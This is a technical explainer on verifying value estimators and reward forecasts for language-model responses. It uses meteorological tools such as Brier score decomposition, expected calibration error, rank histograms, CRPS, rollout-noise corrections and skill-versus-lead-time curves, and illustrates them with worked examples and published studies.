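Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, propose maximising sharpness subject to calibration, because calibration checks alone may not identify the best forecaster. They simulated 10,000 forecasts by each of four forecasters, including an ideal one who used all the available information and one who always gave the long-run distribution. The standard calibration check for forecasts of continuous quantities looked essentially the same for all four. Sharpness can separate the well-calibrated forecasters,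 since the one with more information can make narrower forecasts and remain reliable.

For yes-or-no outcomes, this aim means maximising resolution among reliable forecasts, because the variance of the forecasts equals the resolution when every forecast matches its group's success rate. Recalibrating the example reduces the variance from 0.072 to 0.0504, which is the resolution. The original forecasts were sharper because they were overconfident.

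This equality holds only for reliable forecasts. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, proves that the recalibrated version of a forecast has the best expected score of any forecast that can be computed from the original. But if two forecasts are unreliable, the one with higher resolution can score worse when its poorer reliability outweighs that advantage. A developer who compares estimators by raw Brier score may therefore discard one that would have been better after recalibration.

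Dimitriadis and colleagues compared four methods of forecasting rain in Niamey, Niger, using 86 daily forecasts from each method during the 2016 rainy season. The European weather centre's physics-based system had the worst Brier score, 0.266, while a constant forecast of the base rate would have scored 0.244. But the system also had the largest calibration error, 0.066. If all four methods had been perfectly recalibrated, it would have scored 0.200 and moved from last place to second. That score is somewhat optimistic because the recalibration used the same 86 days.

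### Expected calibration error

Machine-learning papers usually report expected calibration error (ECE) instead of Murphy's terms. To calculate it, an analyst sorts the forecasts into bins, takes the absolute gap between the average forecast and the success rate in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin. With one bin for each forecast value, the example gives 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.14. The forecasts therefore differ from the observed frequencies by 14 percentage points on average, which is easier to grasp than a reliability term of 0.022.

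ECE does not measure resolution. The recalibrated estimator and a constant forecast of 0.46 both have an ECE of zero on these data, but their skill scores are 0.20 and 0, respectively.

Confidence signals with similar ECE can differ in resolution. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared verbal, behavioural and internal signals of language models' confidence in their answers. The researchers preregistered a prediction that the behavioural signal would be the best calibrated. Its ECE was 0.043, compared with 0.036 for the verbal signal and 0.037 for the internal one, but these differences are small enough to be due to chance. The behavioural signal had more than twice the resolution of the verbal one, though part of that difference may come from the questions, because the pooled results use a different set for each signal.

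In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026), the confidence score head had the highest resolution of any method tested (0.064), but its reliability term was about 0.07. These terms nearly cancel in Murphy's formula, so its Brier score without recalibration was close to that of always forecasting the base rate. Selecting by ECE would have favoured other methods, although this one would have had the best Brier score if all of them had been perfectly recalibrated.

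ECE also gives no extra weight to large errors. If an estimator were wrong by 0.70 on 20 responses and exactly right on the other 80, its ECE would again be 0.14, but its reliability term would be 0.098, more than four times the 0.022 in the example. A few very large errors matter when a system abandons responses based on a single forecast.

### How bins distort the results

The estimator in this example gives only three values, but a real estimator may give a value such as 0.8137 only once. Analysts therefore group nearby forecasts into bins, and the results depend on where the bins begin and end.

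Wide bins can hide errors. Suppose 28 of the 40 responses with a forecast of 0.5 had succeeded, instead of 16. The forecasts would have been 0.2 too low for that group and 0.2 too high for the group at 0.9. A single bin covering both groups would have an average forecast and a success rate of 0.7, so its calibration error would be zero.

Binning also means that the three terms of Murphy's decomposition may no longer add up to the Brier score. Merging the groups at 0.5 and 0.2 gives a bin with an average forecast of 0.40 and a success rate of 0.30. The reliability term stays at 0.022, but resolution falls to 0.0384, so the three terms add up to 0.232 instead of 0.220. *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition* (Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe, 2008) derives two additional terms that account for the variation within bins. In the paper's 4,928 forecasts of sea surface temperature,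 the sum of the usual three terms exceeded the true Brier score by up to 25% with only a few bins. Siegert's method of subtracting scores avoids the problem because it keeps the original forecasts.

Narrow bins, by contrast, each contain too few responses for a stable success rate. Even with only three groups, a perfectly reliable estimator would have an average ECE of about 0.05 on samples like the one in the example. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) finds that the number of bins that minimizes bias grows with the sample size. Many papers nevertheless use 15 equal bins, a convention that *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) traces to work from 2015 and 2017. A rule discussed in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) makes the number of bins proportional to the cube root of the sample size, so doubling the number of bins requires eight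 times as many responses.

The number of bins can change how a reliability diagram looks. For one of the Niamey forecasts, Dimitriadis and colleagues got very different diagrams with 9, 10 and 11 bins. Their alternative, CORP, sets the bins from the data using isotonic regression, which fits success rates that never fall as the forecast rises.

The algorithm first sorts the responses by forecast and treats each outcome as its own group. Whenever a group has a lower success rate than the group before it, the algorithm merges the two and averages their outcomes, repeating this until no such pair remains. Suppose five forecasts of 0.2, 0.35, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 have the outcomes 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1. The second and third outcomes are out of order, so the algorithm merges them, and the fitted success rates become 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. The diagram and the score decomposition use these rates as the recalibrated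 forecasts.

In the 100-response example, the success rates rise with the forecast, from 0.10 to 0.40 to 0.70, so CORP leaves the groups unchanged and gives the same terms as Murphy's formula. Dimitriadis and colleagues prove that the two methods agree whenever the success rates rise this way. CORP's main assumption is that a higher forecast never goes with a lower true chance of success. If an estimator gave its highest scores to a type of response that usually fails, CORP would show a flat segment there instead of a decline. A table of outcomes for the highest forecasts would help reveal this fault.

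### Why an analyst should resample prompts

The chance calculations above all assume 100 independent cases. One response to each of 100 separately chosen prompts roughly satisfies this assumption, but many evaluations are structured differently.

Taking several prefixes from one response adds forecasts but no new outcomes, as in the earlier example of 500 responses and 20,000 estimates. If an analyst took ten neighbouring prefixes from each of the 40 responses with a forecast of 0.9, the usual formula would give a standard error of 0.023 for the success rate of 0.70, instead of the correct value of about 0.072.

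Responses to the same prompt have separate outcomes, but they share the prompt's difficulty and any misunderstanding its wording tends to cause. In the extreme case, with ten prompts and ten responses to each, the responses to any one prompt would either all succeed or all fail. The 100 outcomes would then be no more informative than ten, and the standard error of the base rate would be 0.16 instead of 0.05. If the correlation within each prompt were 0.5, the 100 responses would provide about as much information on the base rate as 18 independent ones.

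Meteorologists have a related problem because the weather on neighbouring days is similar. *Uniform reliability tests for forecasting systems with small lead time* (Bröcker, 2020) develops a reliability test that needs no bins and allows for some dependence. The test adds up outcome minus forecast, from the lowest forecast to the highest, and checks whether the running total moves further from zero than chance would explain. In the example, the total divided by 100 goes from −0.02 to −0.06 to −0.14. If the prompts are independent, a reliable estimator would produce a deviation this large less than once in 800 trials.

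Bröcker's proof assumes that each forecast takes account of all earlier outcomes, which is possible for forecasts made one day ahead because today's weather is already known. At longer lead times, some of those outcomes are still unknown, and the test needs further assumptions. A value estimator usually has no access to the grades of other responses to the same prompt, so it can repeat the same error on all of them. In the test, errors on one prompt could then look like a general lack of reliability.

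The analyst can get suitable error bars by resampling whole prompts. *Forecast verification* recommends putting error bounds on scores and lists bootstrapping, which means repeatedly resampling the data, as one method. The choice to resample by prompt follows from the dependence just described. If an evaluation has 200 prompts, the analyst draws 200 from them at random, allowing repeats, and includes every response to each prompt drawn. The analyst then recalculates the base rate, the Brier score, its three terms and the skill score. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives an approximate confidence interval for each measure. With only ten prompts, the interval would be unreliable.

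These intervals can be wide. In the example, the skill of 0.11 has a standard error of about 0.11 even with 100 independent prompts, which is too few to establish that the estimator beats the base rate. If the 100 responses came from ten prompts, and the estimator's advantage over the base rate had a correlation of 0.5 between responses to the same prompt, the standard error would rise to about 0.25. A standard error of 0.02 would require about 3,000 independent prompts. For a fixed number of finished responses, new prompts therefore give a more precise estimate of overall skill than repeated answers to the same prompts.

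## How are forecasts of a numerical reward checked?

A reward model that grades letters from 0 to 1 might give 0.35 or 0.82, so a forecast of its score needs more than a probability of success. A full forecast is a distribution, which gives the probability of every range of scores. Meteorologists often forecast temperature or wind with an ensemble, a set of model runs whose differences show how uncertain the weather is. Rollouts from one prefix can serve as an ensemble, since each is a possible ending with its own reward. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) similarly uses sampled continuations to estimate how likely each final answer is from a given point in the reasoning. The checks below come from weather forecasting, and their application to rewards is derived here.

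### Where the observed reward falls

The probability integral transform (PIT) is the probability that the forecast assigned to rewards at or below the observed one. If an estimator forecasts a normal distribution with mean 0.6 and standard deviation 0.1, and the response earns 0.5, the PIT is 0.16. When the forecasts are reliable, PIT values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their histogram is flat.

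Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen (2017), in *Verification*, simulated 100,000 observations to show how the histogram changes when forecasts are wrong. A forecast standard deviation 25% too small produced a U shape, one twice the correct size produced a dome, and forecasts that were consistently too high or too low produced a slope. In a histogram with ten bars, the two outermost should contain 20% of cases, but they would contain about 34% for the narrow forecasts and 1% for the wide ones.

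Some rewards have values that occur often, such as a score of exactly 0 for any letter that ignores the request. If the forecast gives a score of 0 a 30% chance and the letter scores 0, the analyst draws the PIT at random between 0 and 0.30. Without this step, even a perfect forecast would produce an uneven histogram.

The equivalent for an ensemble is the rank histogram, which is built by counting how many members fall below each observation. Suppose three rollouts from a half-written letter receive rewards of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and the original response receives 0.5. Two rollouts scored lower and one scored higher, so the observed reward is the third lowest of the four. Over many letters, each of the four ranks should occur about 25% of the time.

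If the same model writes the rollouts and the original ending with the same sampling settings, the original ending is one more draw from the same distribution, so the histogram is flat apart from chance variation. A U shape would reveal a mistake in the set-up, such as less random sampling for the rollouts. The test is more informative about forecast quality when the ensemble comes from a model that needs less compute, or from random draws from a value estimator's predicted distribution.

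A U-shaped histogram would mean that such an estimator's distributions are too narrow. A system that abandons any letter with less than a 5% predicted chance of scoring above 0.7 would then abandon some letters whose real chance was above 5%. A domed histogram would mean that the distributions are too wide, and the system would keep some letters with almost no chance of scoring above 0.7.

Siegert notes that a flat PIT histogram does not prove that forecasts are reliable. Suppose an estimator spreads its forecasts evenly from 0 to 0.8 for formal letters and from 0.2 to 1 for informal ones. The formal letters earn between 0 and 0.4, and the informal ones between 0.6 and 1. The formal letters fill the left half of the histogram and the informal letters fill the right half, so the combined histogram is flat. But the average forecast is 0.2 too high for formal letters and 0.2 too low for informal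 ones. Separate histograms for low and high forecasts would show both errors.

### Comparing spread with error

Another check is whether the ensemble's spread matches the size of its errors. *Ensemble Verification I* (Leutbecher, 2024), a set of training slides, compares the average variance of the ensemble members with the average squared error of the ensemble mean. The two should match, within sampling uncertainty, after adjusting for ensemble size.

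That allowance matters when there are only a few rollouts. If the rollouts and the observed reward all come from a distribution with variance σ², the mean of M rollouts has a sampling variance of σ²/M, so its squared error against the observed reward averages σ² + σ²/M. *DIAL* (2026), a paper on weather ensembles, therefore multiplies the sample variance by (M + 1)/M. In the example, this adjustment raises the sample variance from 0.04 to 0.053, while the squared error of the mean is (0.4 − 0.5)² = 0.01. A single letter shows little, because the mean of even a reliable ensemble will sometimes be close to the observed reward and sometimes far from it. If the squared errors averaged 0.10 over several hundred letters with this spread, the ensembles would be too narrow or their means would be biased.

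The averages can also match when the spread is too small for some letters and too large for others. An analyst can check for this by grouping letters by forecast variance and comparing spread with error in each group.

### The continuous ranked probability score

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) measures reliability and sharpness together, and lower scores are better. For rollout rewards x₁ to x_M and an observed reward y, it is

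CRPS = average of |xᵢ − y| − ½ × average of |xᵢ − xⱼ|

The first average is the mean distance between the rollouts' rewards and the observed reward. The second is the mean distance between the rewards of two rollouts, taken over all M² ordered pairs, including each rollout paired with itself. For rollout rewards of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and an observed reward of 0.5, the averages are 0.167 and 0.178. The CRPS is the first minus half the second, 0.167 − 0.089, or about 0.078.

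The CRPS is also the Brier score added up over every possible threshold. For a threshold of 0.45, the forecast probability that the reward is at most 0.45 is 2/3, because two of the three rollouts have rewards in that range. The observed reward was 0.5, so the event did not occur and the squared error is (2/3)² ≈ 0.44. Averaging these squared errors over all thresholds from 0 to 1 again gives 0.078. When the reward can only be 0 or 1, the CRPS equals the ordinary Brier score.

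With only a few rollouts, the score is too high. The CRPS of three rollouts drawn from the right distribution is on average a third higher than the distribution's own score. *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods that minimize an (un)fair score* (2026) adds that the uncorrected score rewards overconfidence. *Fair scores for ensemble forecasts* (Ferro, 2014) studies corrected scores that favour ensembles whose members behave like draws from the same distribution as the observation. The correction for the CRPS leaves out the pairs that match a rollout with itself. The second average then covers six pairs instead of nine and rises to 0.267, which lowers the score to 0.167 − 0.133, or about 0.033.

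Whether to correct the score for ensemble size depends on its purpose. *Evaluating ensemble forecasts by the Ignorance score* (2014) recommends the correction when comparing ensembles of different sizes or judging the distribution behind the members. The *Ensemble forecasts* page in the documentation for the scoringrules software package treats scoring the members as they stand as the default, because a decision-maker usually has no other information. An analyst comparing 8 rollouts from one model with 32 from another should therefore use the corrected score. The uncorrected score is more relevant for a decoder that will act on exactly three rollouts.

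The correction assumes that the members are independent draws, which is true of rollouts sampled separately from one prefix but not of the sequences a beam search keeps. *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models* (2026) describes another flaw in the corrected score. If every member but one equals the observation, the last can take any value without changing the score. For example, rollouts with rewards of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 would get a perfect score of zero for an observed reward of 0.5. *DIAL* avoids this by combining 95% of the corrected score with 5% of the standard one.

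### Estimators that predict only a mean

Many value estimators give a single number. For example, the value function that Mudgal and colleagues use for guided decoding predicts only the expected reward. An analyst can check such an estimator for conditional bias, which is the average error among responses with similar estimates. If responses with estimates near 0.6 earn 0.5 on average, the estimator is about 0.1 too high in that range. A plot of average reward against the estimate is a numerical version of the reliability diagram.

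The estimator predicts only the mean reward, so the analyst cannot check the spread. An estimate of 0.5 is equally correct for a prefix whose completions always receive 0.5 and for one whose completions receive 0 or 1 with equal probability. The exception is when the reward can only be 0 or 1, because the mean then determines the whole distribution.

The CRPS is a poor way to judge an estimate of the mean. *Stress-Testing Dynamical and Generative Downscaling Using Subseasonal Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2026) points out that the CRPS of a single-valued forecast is its absolute error, which favours the median over the mean. To compare a single-number estimator with one that predicts a distribution, an analyst can compare the squared error of the single number with that of the distribution's mean, then use the CRPS to check the distribution separately.

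### Estimators that predict a distribution

Researchers have built several estimators that predict more than the mean reward. For guided decoding, Zhou and colleagues predict a single probability when the reward is 0 or 1. For other rewards, they suggest dividing the reward range into bins and predicting a probability for each. Training then penalises the estimator for giving a low probability to the bin that contains the observed reward.

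They also compared this kind of training with squared error on maths problems. It raised accuracy on validation problems from 81.4% to 82.3% for grade-school questions and from 65.4% to 67.4% for competition questions. But the rewards were 0 or 1, so both versions only had to learn the probability of success. The comparison supports the training method, but it does not show whether a predicted distribution of numerical rewards would have the right spread.

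Similar estimators, called critics, help train language models by reinforcement learning. *Start Classifying* (2026) replaces the usual single-number critic with one that predicts a probability for each category of reward. *DVPO* (2025) and *DFPO* (2026) predict quantiles, the values below which given shares of the rewards should fall. Developers have also trained a process reward model by quantile regression.

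Quantiles are easy to check one at a time, since the reward should fall below the predicted 90% quantile in 90% of cases. Counting these cases doesn't measure how far the reward is from the prediction, so analysts also use a quantile loss. For the 90% quantile, the loss is 0.9 times the difference when the reward is above the prediction and 0.1 times the difference when it is below. If the predicted quantile is 0.8, a reward of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.09 and a reward of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.03. The expected loss is lowest when the prediction is the true 90% quantile.

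In *Zero-Overhead Introspection for Adaptive Test-Time Compute*, Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2025) predict the final reward together with the remaining length, which is the forecast's lead time. At each token, their model assigns a probability to every combination of a reward range and a length range, such as a reward between 0.8 and 0.9 with 200 to 400 tokens left. They argue that a single confidence score cannot show whether a doubtful response is close enough to finished to be worth completing, or how much another attempt would help. For example, a reward that is always 0.5 has the same average as one that is 0 or 1 with equal chance, but taking the better of two attempts raises the average to 0.75 only in the second case.

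In practice, the estimates are trained to predict a learned verifier's score for the finished response rather than its actual correctness, so they must be checked against that score. Suppose the verifier gives 0.7 to every answer in a group, and 70% of them are correct. A forecast concentrated near 0.7 would match the verifier's scores almost perfectly. If the same forecast were checked against correctness, every outcome would be 0 or 1 and lie outside the forecast range, producing an extreme U shape.

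### Noise in the rollouts

An analyst can also compare a value estimate directly with the average reward of several rollouts. This brings the comparison closer to the true value, but the average is still noisy. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) models the number of successes among a fixed number of rollouts as binomial, like the number of heads in repeated tosses of a biased coin. The success frequency is then correct on average but varies by chance. If k of m rollouts succeed and the true value is p,

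expected value of (estimate − k/m)² = (estimate − p)² + p(1 − p)/m

The last term is rollout noise. At p = 0.5 and m = 8 rollouts, it is 0.031, so a perfect estimator would appear to have a typical error of about 0.18. Eight is a realistic number, since *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) uses eight rollouts per step to create training labels.

The true p is unknown, but the rollouts also provide an estimate of the noise. With s = k/m, the average of s(1 − s)/(m − 1) over repeated sets of rollouts is exactly p(1 − p)/m. The corrected squared error is therefore

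(estimate − s)² − s(1 − s)/(m − 1)

If the estimate is 0.7 and four of eight rollouts succeed, subtracting the sampling variance from the squared error gives 0.040 − 0.036 = 0.004. If the estimate is 0.5, the result is −0.036. Negative results are normal for single prefixes, and the analyst should keep them when averaging, because replacing them with zero would overstate the error. For a numerical reward, the analyst subtracts the sample variance of the rollout rewards divided by m, the number of rollouts.

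The subtraction removes only chance variation, so it cannot correct for rollouts written by a model other than the one the estimate is about.

Noise also causes an error when analysts group prefixes by their rollout results. A prefix with a true value of 0.8 succeeds in all eight rollouts about 17% of the time. An analyst who looked only at prefixes with eight successes would conclude that a correct estimate of 0.8 was 0.2 too low. Grouping prefixes by their estimates avoids this error because the rollout noise averages out within each group.

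Comparing two estimators on the same rollouts does not require the correction. The noise adds the same expected amount to both squared errors, so it cancels in their expected difference. Even one rollout per prefix gives an unbiased comparison.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Verification with rollouts takes a lot of compute. An evaluation with 500 prompts, 4 responses to each, 5 lead times per response and 8 rollouts at each lead time needs 500 × 4 × 5 × 8 = 80,000 completions. If the lead times fall 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the way through a response and the rollouts end at about the usual length, the average completion is half a response long. The rollouts then use about as many tokens as 40,000 full responses, compared with 2,000 in the original set.

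How to divide the rollout budget depends on what the analyst wants to measure. Suppose there are 4,000 rollouts for one lead time, with one response per prompt. Suppose also that the true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the estimator's errors are independent of them and roughly normal, with mean zero and standard deviation 0.15. The true mean squared error is then 0.0225. The standard errors below follow from these assumptions.

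| Rollouts per prefix | Prompts | Standard error of the average error | Standard error of the corrected mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,000 | 0.007 | 0.0046 |
| 8 | 500 | 0.009 | 0.0029 |
| 32 | 125 | 0.015 | 0.0035 |

To estimate the average error, it is best to use as many prompts as possible, because rollout noise averages out across prompts. For the mean squared error, two rollouts per prefix are too few because the noise estimate becomes very noisy, while 32 leave too few prompts. The best number in this example is about nine. A more accurate estimator would call for more rollouts per prefix, because its true errors would be smaller relative to the noise.

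These figures don't include the resources needed to find and grade new prompts. If a new prompt takes as many resources as many rollouts, more rollouts per prefix make sense. For AI evaluations in general, *Position* (2025) similarly recommends using a few variants of each question, at least three, and as many questions as the remaining budget allows.

Using four responses per prompt is harder to justify. If the estimator's errors on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, the 2,000 responses would estimate its average error about as precisely as 800 responses to separate prompts, before counting rollout noise. One response to each of 2,000 prompts would need the same 80,000 completions.

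Often the number of prompts is fixed, as in a standard benchmark, and the only choice is how many times to sample each one. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculates how much extra sampling reduces the variance of a model's average score when the questions' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Sampling four answers per question instead of one halves the variance, but even unlimited sampling removes only two-thirds of it, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

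Repeated sampling can help more when comparing two models on the same questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) finds that randomness in the answers usually causes more uncertainty in such comparisons than the choice of questions does. In one comparison on 500 software problems, averaging results over five successive training checkpoints raised the difference from 1.7 to 3.5 standard errors.

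Measuring how value changes within a response takes many more rollouts, because the analyst must subtract one noisy average from another. *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 64 prompts, 8 responses per prompt, 9 positions per response and 128 rollouts per position. That made about 5.9 million rollouts across two training methods with five checkpoints each. Even so, the estimated difference between two positions with values near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.06.

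To reduce the effect of this noise, they also report results for only the changes larger than one estimated standard error. This filter is fairly loose, since a change caused by chance alone would pass it about a third of the time. They calculate confidence intervals by resampling responses while keeping the 64 prompts fixed, so the intervals do not show how much the results would vary with other prompts.

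## How does skill change as more of the response is written?

Weather forecasts usually lose skill as lead time grows, and forecasters show this by plotting skill score against lead time. An analyst can make the same plot for value estimates by scoring them at several points in each response.

If an estimator always gave the true value of a prefix, its average Brier score would never get worse as responses grew. In the pens-and-notebooks problem, the value before the bracket step was 0.80, which gives an expected score of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. After the step, the value is 0.95 in 80% of responses and 0.20 in the rest, so the expected score improves to 0.8 × 0.0475 + 0.2 × 0.16 = 0.07. A trained estimator has no such guarantee, because its errors may grow in long prefixes if its training data contained few of them.

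*PS-PPO* (2026), a paper on training language models by reinforcement learning, measured how early the outcome is settled. It had Qwen2.5-Math-7B write one solution to each of the 500 competition problems in MATH-500, then cut each solution at 50% and 75% of its length and sampled 32 rollouts from each cut. The success rate was at least 0.8 for 73.4% of the problems at the 50% cut and 82.2% at the 75% cut. Among the solutions that ended correctly, 16.9% were below 0.8 at the first cut and 7.1% at the second. Some of these shortfalls are rollout noise, since a prefix with a true success rate of 0.85 falls below 0.8 in about a fifth of samples of 32.

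These figures approximate the true values, so they indicate how much a perfect estimator could predict halfway through, not how well any existing one does. They also don't show how much of the certainty comes from the text written so far, since a problem that the model nearly always solves would pass the 0.8 mark before the first token.

### Three ways to line up responses

Responses differ in length, so an analyst must decide which points in them to compare. The horizontal axis of the skill curve can show tokens written, tokens left or the fraction of the response completed, and the choice can change the curve's shape.

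Suppose half the responses answer easy prompts, are 200 tokens long and succeed 90% of the time. The other half answer hard prompts, are 800 tokens long and succeed 30% of the time. Throughout each response, an estimator forecasts 0.9 if the prompt is easy and 0.3 if it is hard. Its skill over the base rate of 0.60 is 0.375 on all the responses together. On the long responses alone, its skill is zero because it always forecasts their base rate of 0.30.

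| Alignment | Earlier point | Skill | Later point | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens written | 100 written | 0.375 | 400 written | 0 |
| Tokens left | 400 left | 0 | 100 left | 0.375 |
| Fraction complete | 25% | 0.375 | 75% | 0.375 |

The estimator seems to get worse when responses are aligned by tokens written, because the short responses have finished by token 400 and only the long ones remain. Aligning them by tokens left makes it seem to improve, since short responses never have 400 tokens left. Only the third alignment correctly shows that the estimator gains no information from the text.

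This distortion occurs in practice. David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, trained probes to predict whether Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, would solve each of 1,500 maths problems. All 1,500 responses were available at token 4, but only 566 at token 512. The remaining responses were mostly to hard problems, and after token 256 a growing share of them failed. The probe's overall accuracy declined at later positions but stayed nearly constant within the easy and hard groups, so David attributes the decline to the changing sample. The study also stopped every response at 512 tokens, so some of the failures at that point may be responses that were cut off before the model gave an answer.

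One remedy is to measure skill on the same set of responses at every position, for example only those with at least 400 tokens. In the example above, skill would then be zero throughout. However, the result would apply only to long responses, which nobody could select in advance.

For verification, fraction complete is the best default for the horizontal axis, because every response contributes to every point. It mixes very different lead times, since the last tenth of a 4,000-token response is longer than many complete answers, so it helps to plot short and long responses separately. For a system that will act at token 200, tokens written is the better axis, because the system will only have to judge responses still running at that point. A fall in skill along that axis may be a real problem for the system even if the estimator itself has not become worse.

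### Correlations between partial and final scores

Most published curves show a correlation instead of a skill score. Pearson's correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. Kendall's tau compares rankings. It is the share of pairs that are in the same order in both sets, minus the share that are in opposite orders. Both equal 1 when agreement is perfect and are near 0 when the sets are unrelated.

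Two papers from 2024 reached opposite conclusions about ordinary reward models. *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (Sun, Haider and colleagues, 2024) proposed generating many responses at once and repeatedly dropping those with the lowest partial scores. In one example, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters wrote 1,000 responses to a single prompt, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model scored them at token 256 and again at the end. The two scores were substantially correlated. Dropping every response that scored below the eventual winner at token 256 would have saved about 85% of the tokens, but that threshold could be known only after the responses were finished. The researchers then calculated correlations separately for each of 100 prompts and reported that partial and final scores were positively correlated.

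Qiu, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested the same assumption in *TreeBoN* and rejected it. They generated several responses of up to 192 tokens to one prompt, scored each a third of the way through and again at the end, and found "barely any correlation" between the two scores. Cutting the text at the end of a complete phrase helped only slightly. They also tracked scores sentence by sentence with a different reward model. In an answer about statistical variance, the score fell by 6.13 after a sentence introducing a formula, then rose by 4.12 two sentences later, when the answer began to define the symbols. A reward model trained on complete answers probably treats text that stops at a colon as a bad complete answer.

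Both results are now mainly of historical interest, because researchers have since trained reward models to score partial responses. *From Outcomes to Processes* (2025), for example, trains on partial and complete responses together and gives longer prefixes more weight because they are easier to judge. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* trains successive scores to agree.

Later studies of existing reward models reported high correlations, but over short stretches of text. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (Quamar, Areeb and colleagues, 2025) used 50 prompts from a dataset about helpful and harmless behaviour. A Llama 3.1 model wrote responses of up to 128 tokens in blocks of 32, and a reward model with only 0.3 billion parameters scored the partial response after each block. The Pearson correlation with the final score rose from 0.51 after the first block to 0.97 after the third, and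 Kendall's tau rose from 0.42 to 0.84. If there were no ties, these tau values mean the partial scores put 71% of pairs of responses in the same order as the final scores after one block, and 92% after three. After the third block, however, at most 32 tokens were still unwritten.

*Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling* (Cheshmi, Khan and colleagues, 2025) reported how closely process reward models' partial scores on maths problems correlated with their scores at the end of the current reasoning step. The correlations were above 0.78 at 32 tokens and above 0.90 at 64 tokens. The lead time is only the rest of the step, not the rest of the response. The result supports abandoning a step before it is complete, but it does not show that 64 tokens are enough to predict whether a long solution will succeed.

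### How much correlation comes from shared text

Cheshmi and colleagues explain the rise in correlation with a simple model. If every token adds an independent amount to the score, the correlation between the total after τ tokens and the total after all L tokens is

correlation = √(τ/L)

The correlation reaches 0.8 only when the prefix contains 64% of the text. In this model, the tokens already written carry no information about later ones. The correlation arises only because the totals for the prefix and the full response include the same early tokens. Similarly, the rain collected by Wednesday correlates with the week's total even if nobody can forecast Thursday's rain.

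The formula is a useful benchmark for the published correlations, although real reward models do not simply add up token scores. A correlation of 0.78 at 32 tokens implies a total length of about 53 tokens, and 0.90 at 64 tokens implies about 79. Those lengths are plausible for a reasoning step but far too short for most solutions. For a 128-token response, the formula gives 0.50 after 32 tokens and 0.87 after 96. Quamar and colleagues measured 0.51 and 0.97, so their result at 32 tokens is about what shared text alone would produce. A third of the way through a response, the formula gives 0.58, well above the near-zero correlation in *TreeBoN*.

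A correlation from shared text still counts as predictive ability, because the quality of the text so far is part of the final result. But it does not show that the estimator can predict anything about what the model has yet to write.

Horvitz, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reasoning with Masked Diffusion Language Models*, tested a different signal, the probability that the model would give the correct answer if it had to answer immediately. Every five tokens, they added a phrase introducing the final answer and recorded the log-probability of the correct one. Within each tenth of the response, they correlated these measurements with whether the model's own final answer was correct. For Llama and Qwen models with 8 and 7 billion parameters, the signal was only weakly informative until late in the response. It worked better for LLaDA, a diffusion model that learns to fill in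 missing words anywhere in a text, and predicted LLaDA's correctness better than a process reward model with 7 billion parameters.

This signal requires the correct answer, so it can help developers label training data but cannot guide a response to a new question. The Llama and Qwen curves also exclude solutions longer than 128 tokens, so they cover only 703 of the 1,319 school maths problems for Llama and 578 for Qwen.

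### Why the studies disagree

Several differences between the studies could explain their results, including the amount of text scored. Sun and colleagues scored prefixes of 256 tokens, while a third of a response in *TreeBoN* was at most 64 tokens.

The reward model also matters. *TreeBoN* compared two kinds of partial score in the same tree search. With the ordinary reward model, the search beat the standard method of choosing the best of 128 complete responses only 50.5% of the time at 192 tokens, which is no better than chance. The win rate rose to 63.6% when the partial score was instead based on how much more likely the text was under a preference-trained model than under the same model before that training. This advantage had disappeared at 768 tokens, where the win rates were 53.0% with the reward model and 51.3% with the replacement. A score that works for short responses may therefore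 be of little use for long ones.

The change in skill probably also depends on the task. On a harmlessness prompt, the first sentence often shows whether the model will refuse, and the rest follows from it. In a maths solution, an arithmetic slip is hard to predict from a correct opening 300 tokens earlier. None of the studies compared tasks while keeping the model, length and scoring method the same, so this explanation is an inference. The studies also used models with no more than about 8 billion parameters, and the curves may look different for the much stronger models now in use.

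### Correlation ignores bias and scale

*Forecast verification* lists bias, association, accuracy and skill as separate properties, and correlation measures only association. Adding 3 to every estimate, or halving them all, would leave the correlation unchanged, so a score with a very high correlation can still be an unreliable forecast.

In an example from Sun and colleagues' paper, the prompt asked how to steal money from a bank account. A response that refused scored 2.92 at the intermediate point and 8.19 at the end. A response that began to explain the method scored −1.88 and then −0.50. The intermediate scores ranked the two responses correctly, but as forecasts of the final scores they were too low by 5.27 and 1.38. A system that abandoned every response scoring below 4 at that point would have discarded the refusal. Sun and colleagues note that scores also vary greatly between prompts,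 and their method compares responses to the same prompt rather than applying one fixed threshold.

For a numerical reward, a standard identity connects correlation with skill relative to always forecasting the average reward:

skill = r² − (r − s_f/s_o)² − (b/s_o)²

Here r is the Pearson correlation, s_f and s_o are the standard deviations of the estimates and of the final rewards, and b is the average estimate minus the average reward. The second term is the loss from the wrong scale, and the third is the loss from bias. Suppose the correlation is 0.9, the final rewards have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and the estimates have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. Skill is then 0.81 − 0.16 − 2.25 = −1.60, far worse than forecasting 5 every time.

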